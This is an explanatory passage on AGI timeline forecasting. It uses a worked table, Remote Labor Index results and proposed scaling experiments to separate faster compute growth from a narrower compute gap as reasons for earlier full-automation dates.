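The forecast time to full automation depends on the remaining compute gap divided by the growth rate of effective compute, so an earlier date can reflect a smaller gap, faster growth, or both. Suppose a forecaster first thinks AI is 2 OOMs short of the 20 percent mark and 8 short of full automation, with effective compute growing by 1 OOM a year. The forecaster then halves the time to full automation, from 8 years to 4.

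| Reason for the revision | Compute gap (OOMs) | OOMs per year | 20 percent mark | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 6 | 1 | In 2 years | In 8 years |
| Faster growth | 6 | 2 | In 1 year | In 4 years |
| Narrower gap | 2 | 1 | In 2 years | In 4 years |
| AI already further along | 6 | 1 | 2 years ago | In 4 years |

The three revisions differ only in when the 20 percent mark is reached. To tell them apart before full automation, researchers would have to measure the share of paid work that AI can do at two well-separated levels of effective compute. If the gap is narrower, each order of magnitude of effective compute adds more to that share, whereas faster growth only shortens the time each one takes.

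Existing signals don't distinguish between faster growth, a shorter distance and a narrower gap. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect late dates should reconsider if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks or automates more than half of AI research. Agents have already done months of useful work on easily checked software. Either signal is a good reason to move a date, whichever of the three caused it.

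The Remote Labor Index, the test of freelance projects, comes closest to providing two measurements. Its best result rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 15.8 percent in July 2026. If progress follows an S-shaped curve and effective compute grows 12- to 24-fold a year, that rise implies that going from 20 to 99 percent takes 2.4 to 3.1 OOMs more effective compute, which would be a narrower gap than Davidson's. But some of the rise came from a better set-up and a larger budget, which makes the curve look too steep, and the curve for a broader mixture of work would be flatter.

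Repeating such tests as new models come out would only partly solve the problem, because gains limited to easily checked tasks would still inflate estimates of effective compute. A better experiment would train several models by the same method with different amounts of compute and test them on the same large sample of paid work. Because the algorithms would not change, the results would show directly how much each tenfold increase in training compute adds to the share of work AI can do.

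The sample would have to include work that is difficult to specify and check. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the difference between clean and messy work as one of the four largest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. The best attempts to measure it include simulated vending-machine businesses and a real café where AI manages staff, suppliers and official paperwork. Evidence that larger models trained by the same method improved as quickly at running the café as at writing software would support a narrow gap. If they improved only at writing software, the gap would be wide, even if the forecast date were early.
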